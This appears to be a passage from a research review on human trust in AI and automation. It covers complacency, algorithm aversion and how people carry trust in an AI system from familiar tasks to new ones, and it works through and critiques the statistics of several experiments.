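A good record lowers the estimated chance of a mistake. If an official starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then after n outputs, all correct, she should estimate a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next will be wrong. After 58 correct summaries this chance is 1/60, and after that she saves time by not checking. She should still check occasionally because the supplier may change the system, but given her experience, it would be reasonable for her to check much less often.

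The same habit would be a mistake on the agreement. If missing an error is 10,000 times worse than having to check, an official would need 9,998 correct outputs before it made sense to stop checking, even if the system is as accurate at advising as at summarizing. She can therefore judge the AI's accuracy correctly on both tasks and still be complacent on the second, because she has carried over how often she checks as well as how much she trusts it.

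Moray and Inagaki's objection has some merit when applied to the 1993 experiment. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and Parasuraman and colleagues describe no penalty for missing a malfunction. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant would have had to look at the gauges about 60 times per block to be sure of catching every one. With the better software, that is 30 looks for each failure by the software. A participant who looked less often may simply have been following instructions.

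Two other results suggest that the constant group did check too little. The variable group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so closer monitoring seems to have interfered little with its other work. And participants with the less reliable software had three and a half times as many failures to find as those with the better software, but did not catch a significantly different share of them. People who were weighing the effort of checking against its benefits would have looked more often when there was more to find. Neither argument is conclusive, because both rely on finding no significant difference in a small sample.

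Bahner, Hüper and Manzey come closer to meeting the objection, since they compared what people checked with what they needed to check. But their standard is complete verification, which isn't necessarily the best use of a person's time. An ideal participant might also skip some readings if the aid is right in nearly every case and a fault is easy to repair. The experiments show clearly that people check a reliable aid incompletely and then miss its failures, though it is less clear how much of this is a mistake.

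### Why experience sometimes lowers reliance

Other experiments found that people give up on good aids too easily. Parasuraman and Riley call neglect of automation "disuse" and overreliance on it "misuse". They say false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people whether a camouflaged soldier was present in photographs of terrain, and a computer aid gave its own answer. Participants expected the aid to do well before they used it. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and increased their reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

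In several experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants forecast how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers named this pattern algorithm aversion.

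At first sight these results contradict the complacency experiments, but the conditions were very different.

| Experiment | How users found out about errors | What researchers measured | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, constant reliability | Only by noticing them in time | Failures caught | Detection stayed low |
| Life-support simulator | By checking, or from the red light after a wrong repair | Readings opened and wrong diagnoses followed | Less complete checking if the aid had never failed |
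| Camouflaged soldiers | The experimenters let them see the errors | Trust and reliance | Both fell after errors |
| Student forecasts | The experimenters showed them the true results | Choice of forecaster | Fewer people chose the model |

The most important difference is whether people see the errors. In the forecasting experiments, participants learned the right answers without having to check, and since no forecaster gets every student right, they repeatedly saw the model miss. People also notice false alarms, because they respond and find nothing wrong. They get no such evidence when a system misses a malfunction or when a summary they haven't read contains a mistake.

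The forecasting participants also made a deliberate choice about whether to rely on the model, and they had no other task to attend to. People in the simulators were occupied with two other jobs and never decided to trust the software. The two kinds of experiment therefore measure different things, and the same official could refuse to bet on a model when asked directly but still fail to check its output on a busy afternoon.

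Visible errors don't always reduce reliance. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students sorted letters from numbers while correcting the position of a marker. They could hand the sorting to an aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but use did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third used the aid throughout a period of failure. The people who chose the aid may have been those who most wanted to be free of the task, and they had no more time for it after the aid failed.

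If an office's AI adviser invents a quotation and a minister reads it out in public, officials may stop using it even for work it does well. If it leaves things out and nobody notices, they will probably check it less and less. The second case is more dangerous when trust is built up through routine use, because officials' reliance would grow fastest where they learn least about the system's errors.

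### Repeated use of language models

The tasks in these experiments, such as monitoring gauges and fault alarms, had one right answer, and the software did not converse with people. Language models give fluent advice on almost anything, so reliance on them might develop differently. Experiments that follow people over repeated use of language models have mostly measured attitudes rather than whether people check the advice.

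The experiment closest to this question is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. It randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot: one kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who started, 999 finished, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

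Repeated use mattered more than personalization. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it, and said they were more willing to act on its advice. The changes were small. Measured against the ordinary variation in a person's answers, perceived competence rose by 0.15 standard deviations per session and stated willingness to act on advice by 0.08. People who received personalized advice were at first less willing to follow it than the others, but the gap narrowed over the five days for those whose chatbot had a profile.

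The version without memory could not have learned anything about its users, yet their ratings of its competence rose as fast as everyone else's, while their ratings of how appropriate its answers were did not change. This suggests that familiarity itself raised their opinion of the chatbot. But the topic changed every day, which may explain part of the rise, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been among the 10% who dropped out. The study also had no group that answered the same questions for five days without using a chatbot.

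Participants had only asked for advice, but afterwards they found it more acceptable for people to seek care (up 0.45 points) and friendship (up 0.47) from chatbots, and to share intimate information with them (up 0.74). The rating for seeking advice rose by 0.17. By the end, participants were also more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. These are attitudes, not decisions to rely on an AI, but they suggest that using AI for one purpose can make people more open to using it for others.

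Akbulut and colleagues also summarize several related experiments. Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, and measured attachment and wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that repeated exposure to a flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with human company. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring reliance. In their study, people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But each person had only one conversation, and the study relied on self-reports.

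Repeated use of a language model therefore seems to raise trust and stated reliance, at least slightly and over a few days. These outcomes do not show whether it reduces checking. Checking would also be hard to measure for relationship advice, because people have no reading to open that would show the advice is wrong. An experimenter could repeat the life-support design with a chatbot by planting mistakes in document summaries and recording how often people open the originals over several weeks.

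The total exposure was also short, at less than two hours over five daily conversations. Participants in the 1993 experiment spent about as long in the flight simulator. An official who uses an AI system every working day for eight months has far more time to form habits and more opportunities to discover its mistakes.

Akbulut and colleagues included one behavioural test. On the last day, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions, so personalization made little difference. The test could not show whether the five days of chatbot use made a difference, because every participant had completed them and the researchers gave the test only once. Adding a group of new users would have let the researchers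 measure whether experience discussing relationships with a chatbot carried over to judging its advice about objects.

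## Experiments that move one system to a new task

Few experiments have varied how well people see a system perform on one task and then asked how much they trust it on another. In those that have, performance on the first task partly affected trust on the second, but the size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the published figures.

### One assistant and three jobs

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three ten-item tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items. They randomly assigned participants to one of the six possible task orders.

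Before each job, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next item right. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and gave their rating again. They earned £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

In the main comparison, participants who finished one job 10 points more confident in the assistant than others started the next about 3 points more confident (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). A simpler regression that doesn't adjust for stable differences between people gives 4.3 points (0.432). By the first estimate, two people who finished the grammar job at 80 and 40 would start the next job about 12 points apart, compared with 40 if their confidence carried over completely.

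Participants had little other basis for telling the jobs apart. The assistant was three times as accurate on picture questions as on grammar, but after adjusting for previous belief, participants' starting beliefs were 2.5 points lower for pictures, a difference that was not significant. They could not have known about the accuracy gap in advance, and some had probably seen AI tools correct grammar well. Still, their first impressions of a new job did not help them anticipate where the assistant was weak.

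Within each job, beliefs moved in the right direction but too slowly. To work out how fast each person's belief should have moved, Biswas and colleagues asked participants how they would change it if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The less someone would change a belief, the more firmly they held it. Suppose a participant starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer should lower it to 63%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule requires, so hers would fall to about 66%.

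After ten grammar items, only three of them right, this participant would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 49% if she followed Bayes' rule. Updating at half speed, she would estimate about 59%, nearly twice its real accuracy. Slow updating therefore means that people bring an outdated belief to the new task and, if that belief is too high, take a long time to lower it. The estimate that people update at half speed is somewhat uncertain, because the main analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Many participants' hypothetical answers failed the researchers' consistency checks, although looser checks gave similar results.

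Participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. The effect of carry-over on reliance would still be small. If the chance of handing over an item is around 50%, believing the assistant is 3 points more accurate raises that chance by about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the belief causes the difference.

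### How much of the correlation is carry-over

A person's beliefs about two tasks can be correlated even when no trust carries over from one to the other, because a trusting person will rate the assistant highly on every task, whatever it does. In this experiment, starting beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

The regression behind the 0.296 figure allows each participant their own general level of belief, but it assumes that this level is unrelated to what they believed at the end of the previous job. That is unlikely, since trusting people will tend to finish high as well as start high. The result did not change when Biswas and colleagues controlled for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, but they left the scale of willingness to trust automation out of this check.

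An appendix table compares each participant only with themselves. It tests whether people who finished the second job with a higher belief than they finished the first also started the third with a higher belief than they started the second. The coefficient falls to 0.041, which is not distinguishable from zero. On its own, this would suggest that nearly all of the original correlation came from stable differences between people.

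This comparison has the opposite bias. Suppose a participant starts the second job unusually optimistic. Because she updates slowly, she probably also finishes it with an unusually high belief. By the third job her mood is back to normal, so her starting belief falls just after her finishing belief has risen. This pattern can hide real carry-over, and could hide a lot of it when each person changes jobs only twice. The true coefficient is probably between 0.04 and 0.43.

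The random order of the jobs gives cleaner evidence, because it made the assistant's accuracy on a participant's previous job unrelated to the participant's personality. When Biswas and colleagues used this accuracy in place of the finishing belief, each extra percentage point raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points (standard error 0.023). People who came from the picture questions, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, therefore started about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. Carry-over seems to be real, but small for a 60-point difference in accuracy.

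Biswas and colleagues put more weight on another regression, in which the effect of past accuracy was only 0.018 and not significant. They conclude that people's impressions of the assistant, rather than its true accuracy, shape their starting belief in the next job. But that regression also controls for what people believed at the end of the previous job. If accuracy affects the next starting belief by changing that earlier belief, controlling for the earlier belief removes most of the effect. We would therefore expect a result near zero even if the assistant's record mattered a great deal.

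The kind of job may have contributed to the 5-point difference along with accuracy, and the design cannot rule this out because the assistant was always 30% accurate on grammar and 90% accurate on pictures. People who think grammar is easy for a computer might lose more confidence when an assistant fails at it than when it fails at planning a trip. The researchers could have separated the two effects by varying which job got which accuracy, while still showing everyone all three levels.

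It is also unclear whether the good record raised beliefs or the bad record lowered them. Bootstrapping trust depends on a good record raising beliefs, but the bad record could have caused the whole gap. To find out, the researchers would need to compare both groups with people starting the same job with no experience of the assistant. The experiment included such people, because each job came first for a third of the participants, but the analysis of carry-over used only the second and third jobs.

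### Why zero is the wrong benchmark

Biswas and colleagues call any carry-over irrational. They argue that the jobs are unrelated, so a rational user would start each one afresh and the coefficient would be zero. This is correct only if r, the correlation between ability on one job and ability on another, is zero. Otherwise the rational coefficient is r itself, so a rational user who thought r was 0.3 would produce a coefficient of about 0.3.

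That would be a fairly reasonable guess. Correlations between AI benchmarks are mostly higher than this, even after researchers adjust for the age or scale of the models. By that standard, participants may have carried over too little. The comparison is loose because benchmark correlations describe differences between many AI models, while participants had met only one assistant and did not know how it had developed its abilities.

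The script made carry-over misleading, which participants could not have foreseen. It used three accuracies, 30%, 60% and 90%, once each. After a job with 90% accuracy, the remaining two averaged 45%, and after one with 30%, they averaged 75%. A participant who knew this, but not which job had which accuracy, should have lowered their expectations after a success. The correct coefficient was therefore −0.5, not zero. A sensible person without access to the script would not have chosen zero either.

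A better experiment would let participants learn the correlation between assistants' performance on two jobs. They could first see several assistants' scores on both jobs, with the scores closely related for one group of participants and unrelated for another. They would then use a new assistant on the first job and predict how well it would do on the second. If people reason well, those who saw related scores should carry over more trust. If both groups carry over the same amount, they are following a general habit.

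Carrying trust over to a new task can do harm even when it is rational. Someone who correctly assumes a correlation of 0.3 will still be far too optimistic about some systems and too pessimistic about others. Biswas and colleagues are right to worry about products that combine strong and weak functions behind one interface. They suggest showing users how reliable the system is in each area, which would help even users who reason perfectly.

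### Similar tasks and harder tasks

Grammar, travel and pictures have little in common, and Biswas and colleagues did not ask participants how similar the tasks seemed. Soh and colleagues varied task similarity and difficulty separately in the experiment that supplied the data for their trust models. They recruited 32 people with an average age of 24, mostly through advertisements on a university campus and online. Participants watched a real household robot fetch objects or move around a room, and used a virtual-reality headset to ride in a simulated self-driving car that parked or navigated junctions and roundabouts.

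For each machine, participants first sorted twelve tasks into two categories and two levels of difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. They then watched it attempt two tasks from one of the four groups, where it either succeeded at both or failed at both, and rated their trust for the same three tasks again. Of these three, one matched the tasks they had watched in both category and difficulty, one differed only in difficulty, and one differed only in category. This design separates the effects of difficulty and category.

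Task similarity had a large effect. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot differed by an average of 0.28 points between the task they had watched and another in the same category, and by 1.78 points between the watched task and one in the other category. For both the robot and the car, trust also changed more for tasks in the same category as the demonstration than for tasks in a different category. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. One who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes.

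Participants also filled in Muir's questionnaire about their general trust in the machine. Their answers correlated very strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust on tasks like the ones they had watched, but less strongly (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust on tasks in the other category. If people applied one level of trust to everything, the two correlations should have been about equally high. If an office asks its staff how much they trust an AI system, their answers will therefore reflect their trust on tasks they have seen it do more than on tasks they haven't.

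Soh and colleagues also report that the demonstrations changed trust in the other category, although by less. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they measured the size of the difference between two ratings and ignored its direction. If one person moves from 4 to 5 and another moves from 5 to 4, the average change is 1, although overall trust is unchanged. The measure is above zero whenever people answer a little inconsistently. A group that rated the tasks twice without watching any demonstrations would have shown how much of the change was inconsistency. The comparison between categories doesn't have this problem if people were about equally inconsistent in both.

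The difficulty of the new task also mattered. After participants watched successful demonstrations, their trust in the car differed from their trust on the demonstrated task by 1.25 points for an easier task and 2.43 points for a harder one. For the household robot, the differences were 0.5 and 2.0. The paper's text gives the larger figure for the easier tasks, apparently by mistake, since it also describes the difference for those tasks as smaller. Seeing a machine do something difficult seems to persuade people that it can do something easy, but not the reverse.

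This reasoning is sensible, since anyone who can lift a heavy box can usually lift a light one. It is less clear that the figures measure carry-over, because they are gaps between two ratings taken after the demonstrations, not changes caused by them. Participants may have trusted the car on easy tasks from the beginning, so that a successful hard task only raised their rating for hard tasks to the same level. Each comparison also includes only about 15 people, because the other participants watched failures. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

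If the asymmetry is real, it favours caution when bootstrapping trust from easy tasks to hard ones. An official who has seen an AI system write good summaries would not automatically trust it to advise on an agreement. But this caution depends on the official recognizing that the new task is harder. Participants sorted the tasks themselves, and it is easy to see that driving through a roundabout with other cars is harder than driving through an empty one. A language model produces a recommendation as quickly and fluently as a summary, so the output doesn't show that one was harder for it than the other.

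The experiment also tested difficulty rather than stakes. The researchers deliberately kept the failures non-catastrophic: the robot failed to grasp an object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped in the wrong position. Participants only rated their trust and never had to depend on either machine. Soh and colleagues expect the results to hold when a robot's actions affect people's own goals. They cite their later experiments, where trust also carried over when participants faced bonuses and penalties and could take control from the machine.

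### Tasks that users cannot judge

In the experiments on the three jobs and the two machines, participants could see whether the system had succeeded. An official who asks about an irreversible agreement may have no way to tell good advice from bad, so she can judge the system only by how well it answers questions she understands. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) created this situation in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* by mixing items participants knew with items they didn't.

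Half of the 300 participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Familiar shapes included circles and triangles, and familiar animals included cats and dogs. The unfamiliar shapes were invented and had names such as "Tenectus", while the unfamiliar animals were real but obscure, such as the markhor, a wild goat. A simulated AI labeled each picture, and participants said whether they thought the label was accurate and how confident they were. They got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

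Participants saw 30 pictures, and an unfamiliar one always followed a familiar one. The AI was 80% accurate on the first ten pictures, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Before the last ten, most participants saw a message intended to restore their trust.

The division between familiar and unfamiliar items worked as planned. Participants correctly judged the AI's labels for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals. On the unfamiliar items they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Their confidence was 98 or 99 out of 100 on familiar items and between 43 and 47 on unfamiliar ones.

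Participants were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar item when it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Pareek and colleagues report that, for shapes, the odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high after a correct familiar label as after a mistake. For animals, they were 1.56 times as high. If half of the participants accepted a label after a mistake, about 62% would accept one after a correct label for shapes, and about 61% for animals. In written answers, most participants described using the familiar items as a guide to whether to accept the unfamiliar labels.

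The published statistics for animals are inconsistent. The reported odds ratio is 1.56, but the regression coefficient of 0.576 implies about 1.78. The reported ratio also falls just outside the range of 1.57 to 2.02 implied by the coefficient and its standard error. For shapes, the coefficient of 0.472 implies 1.60, close to the reported 1.62. Both ratios for animals indicate an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

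It is also unclear how much of the effect was an immediate reaction to the previous picture. Most of the familiar mistakes came in the middle ten pictures, when participants had seen many errors and trusted the AI less in general. The regression adjusted for differences between people but not for which set of ten pictures an item was in. It therefore could not distinguish someone who gradually lost trust during the second phase from someone who reacted separately to each familiar label.

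Trust ratings fell in the second phase, but by less than the drop in accuracy might suggest. Accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, while average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. People who had trusted the AI more in the first phase still trusted it more in the second. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, though some people may give higher ratings throughout.

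Pareek and colleagues say participants calibrated their trust. This is right in that participants did not accept every label on subjects they knew nothing about, but it did not make their judgements accurate. If the AI was equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar items, accepting every unfamiliar label would have been right 60% of the time. Participants tried to be selective and were right about 50% of the time. They could use the familiar items to estimate roughly how reliable the AI was at that point, but not to identify which unfamiliar labels were wrong.

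A system's record on familiar items is a useful guide to unfamiliar ones only if it is about as accurate on both. Pareek and colleagues warn that if its accuracy differs, judging it by that record can create undeserved trust or distrust. They suggest guiding users towards familiar tasks where the system performs about as well as on unfamiliar ones. An official could ask the AI about an old agreement whose consequences she knows well before asking about the new one. She would learn more from this than from another hundred summaries. However, the old agreement may have been widely discussed in the model's training data, unlike the new one.

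### The first decision on a new task

These experiments differ in what participants could see and how much they could lose, but none comes close to the office's situation.

| Experiment | What changed | Record before the change | Could users see mistakes? | Money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | The job | 10 or 20 items | Yes, after every item | A bonus of up to £3 |
| Soh and colleagues | Category or difficulty | 2 demonstrations | Yes | None |
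| Pareek and colleagues | Whether users knew the answer | Up to 29 pictures | Only on familiar items | None, as everyone received $4 |

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment could start a new task with the wrong belief about the assistant and still correct it at little loss. Someone who trusted it too much on grammar might lose a few pence on the first item, then have nine more on which to adjust. A person entering an irreversible agreement makes only one decision, so it depends entirely on the belief they bring to it, not on how quickly they learn.

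To estimate that belief roughly, suppose that eight months of good summaries raise an official's estimate of the AI's accuracy on summaries from 70% to 95%. Biswas and colleagues' main coefficient implies that her starting estimate for advice on agreements would be about 7 points higher than if she had never used the system. Their lowest estimate implies an increase of 1 point, and their highest implies 11. All of these are well short of the full 25 points, but any of them could change her decision in a close case.

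This calculation assumes that people carry over the same share of their trust after using a system for months as after using it for ten items. The share might grow if long use leads people to form the general judgement that Muir calls dependability. It might also shrink, because long use gives people more chances to learn that the AI is better at some tasks than others, as when the officials notice that its draft replies are worse than its summaries. All the experiments were too short to show which happens.

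Task similarity could also make carry-over larger in the office than in the laboratory. Summarizing a treaty and advising on one may seem much more alike to an official than grammar and travel planning, or fetching a cup and crossing a room.

The experiments also could not detect changes in how carefully people check. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants either answered an item themselves or accepted the assistant's answer without seeing it first. Pareek and colleagues' participants saw each label but had nothing to check it against. An official, by contrast, can compare a recommendation with the text of the treaty or ask a lawyer. She might say that she trusts the AI less on treaties but still check its advice as briefly as she does in routine work. A study of stated beliefs would not detect that habit.

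All three measured trust in a system's abilities, but not trust that it would act in the user's interests. People may generalize more broadly about intentions than about abilities, because they tend to see honesty as part of a person's character but expect skills to vary from task to task. If officials think of AI systems this way, months of honest-looking summaries could persuade them that a system has no agenda of its own on treaties, even if they doubt its expertise.

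Finally, Biswas and colleagues' participants learned about every mistake the assistant made, whereas officials check only a few summaries. Those officials could therefore bring to the agreement a higher and less accurate belief about the assistant's reliability than any participant formed, even if they carry over the same share of it.

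## Studies of what people infer from one answer, or one system, to another

In the experiments that changed the task, participants saw at least two results, and usually ten or more, before they judged the system on something new. Other researchers have studied a smaller inference, from an AI's answer to one question to its likely answer to another, and a larger one, from one AI system to a different system. Both inferences occur in the government office, where officials see one output at a time and the supplier may replace the model.

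### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an AI's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. They call this relationship the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked for the estimate again. The questions came from 79 standard AI test tasks, in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements without naming any model to the participants.

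In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs changed nobody's estimate. To find more pairs that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses and used it to choose most of the later pairs. BERT learned, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy would not affect their expectations about arithmetic. Of the final 492 pairs, 43% changed people's beliefs. BERT had rated two thirds of the 492 among the most likely to do so.

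This is evidence that people do not apply one level of trust to every task. If they did, any answer would change what they expected on every question. Participants often changed their minds when the questions were related, so they were not simply unwilling to do so. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people see some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely connected than others.

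But a single answer is very little evidence, and small effects can add up. Suppose an official gives the AI a 70% chance of advising well and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen nine pieces of its advice. If she counts each summary it writes as a hundredth of a piece of advice, one good summary raises her estimate to 70.03%, which she would report as no change. After 900 summaries, 95% of them right, her estimate is 82.5%. Vafa and colleagues studied inferences from one answer only, and they suggest testing how people combine several.

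*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) examined such combined impressions, with less reassuring results. It found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. The two results are compatible, since a person may infer almost nothing about an AI's arithmetic from one answer about television and still believe that the AI is generally clever.

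Wrong answers seem to change more beliefs than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would update after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People's actual survey responses showed the same pattern. This need not be a bias. If someone expects an AI to be right 70% of the time, a wrong answer is more surprising and should move their estimate more than twice as far as a right one.

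### Scoring beliefs when mistakes are costly

People use an AI for the questions they think it can answer, so a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users who see that the first is good only for arithmetic will ask it nothing else and always get right answers. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

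To test how well people's beliefs match real models, the researchers score each belief by whether the model's answer was in fact right:

- if the answer is right, the score is b, the person's belief that it would be right
- if the answer is wrong, the score is α × (1 − b), where α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one

They add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, which gives a result between 0 and 1. A user who gains one unit from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the AI only if b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. In the example agreement, wrong advice lost 999 times what right advice gained, so the threshold is 99.9%.

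Suppose an AI gets one question right and another wrong. One official had given it an 80% chance of being right on each question, and a second had given it 40%. When α is 1, both officials score 0.5. When α is 99, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.60, because nearly all the weight falls on the wrong answer, and the second official had less confidence in that answer than the first.

Vafa and colleagues calculated the scores for eight language models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

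| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which leads people to overuse them when mistakes are costly. In one of their examples, people who saw a model correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could say which of two acts was clearly wrong, but it failed to do so.

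The high-stakes result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, so people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's disadvantage is only about one percentage point in that estimate, a difference small enough that chance could produce it. The calculation used 500 pairs of questions, and if GPT-4 got a quarter of them wrong, about 125 answers determined its score.

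The formula also leaves out the decision to use the model. A user who needs 99% confidence and has 62% would not use any of these models, so the extra point of belief would do no harm. The danger is in questions where people are almost certain and wrong, and an average doesn't show how common those are.

Participants also received $2.50 whatever they answered, and the researchers calculated the stakes afterwards by applying weights. People with something to lose might have made more cautious estimates or thought harder about whether the two questions were related. The models are now several generations old. The survey responses may still describe how people generalize, because participants judged an unnamed model, but the scores need recalculating with current models, which fail on different questions.

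### Errors that a person would not make

In one of the clearest patterns in BERT's predictions, seeing an AI correctly answer a basic question about colours would rarely change people's beliefs about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but seeing it get the basic question wrong often would. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute such patterns to "human projection", the assumption that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People who assume this treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability.

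They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, though the effect was about half as large as when they predicted another person's performance. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants' belief that ChatGPT would solve it fell by 3.2 points, compared with 6.5 points for a random person. As the theory predicts, participants lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after learning that it had failed an easier problem, and raised them more after learning that it had solved a harder one.

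Projection can lead people to trust an AI too much at one task because it succeeded at another. In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind, and the best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones.

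The researchers presented the AI to half of the participants as a humanlike assistant, with a name and a typing effect, and to the others as a "black box". With the humanlike version, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. So a humanlike presentation encouraged people to generalize from hard problems to easy ones, but even then most treated the two differently. Generalizing also had only a modest effect on the score. Giving the AI every problem would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

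Projection could make an AI's most impressive routine office work misleading. No official could summarize a 400-page engineering report in seconds, so one who sees an AI do it may take this as a sign of exceptional general ability. She may then trust the AI with judgements that seem easier to her, such as whether a neighbouring government is likely to keep its word.

Projection also affects which mistakes people forgive. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real errors by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Both groups saw equally useless answers to the same questions, but one group's answers were closer to what a person might say. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Belief in the chatbot's ability fell 80% more after the less understandable errors. Of the parents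 who saw those errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Later, 1.3% of them used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these are only about 6 and 15 people.

A newer experiment did not find a clear effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. Each participant saw the tool fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding procedure gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

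Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is, so the difficulty of the task an AI fails may affect attitudes more than decisions. The experiment was large enough to make a true difference of five cents unlikely, but too small to rule out one of two or three cents.

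The results may conflict because participants saw different information. Participants in the mathematics experiment learned one result before revising their belief, while those in Anthis and colleagues' study saw ten results and then a summary that included the error rate. Knowing the error rate, the second group had less need to judge the tool's ability from the kind of mistake it made. The diagrams also appeared in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of mistakes easy to learn. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged.

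Whether an AI makes an error also seems to matter more than how strange the error is. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants rated an AI that looked for people near a train. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed somebody who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed somebody a human would easily have seen.

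### Expecting an AI to choose as we would

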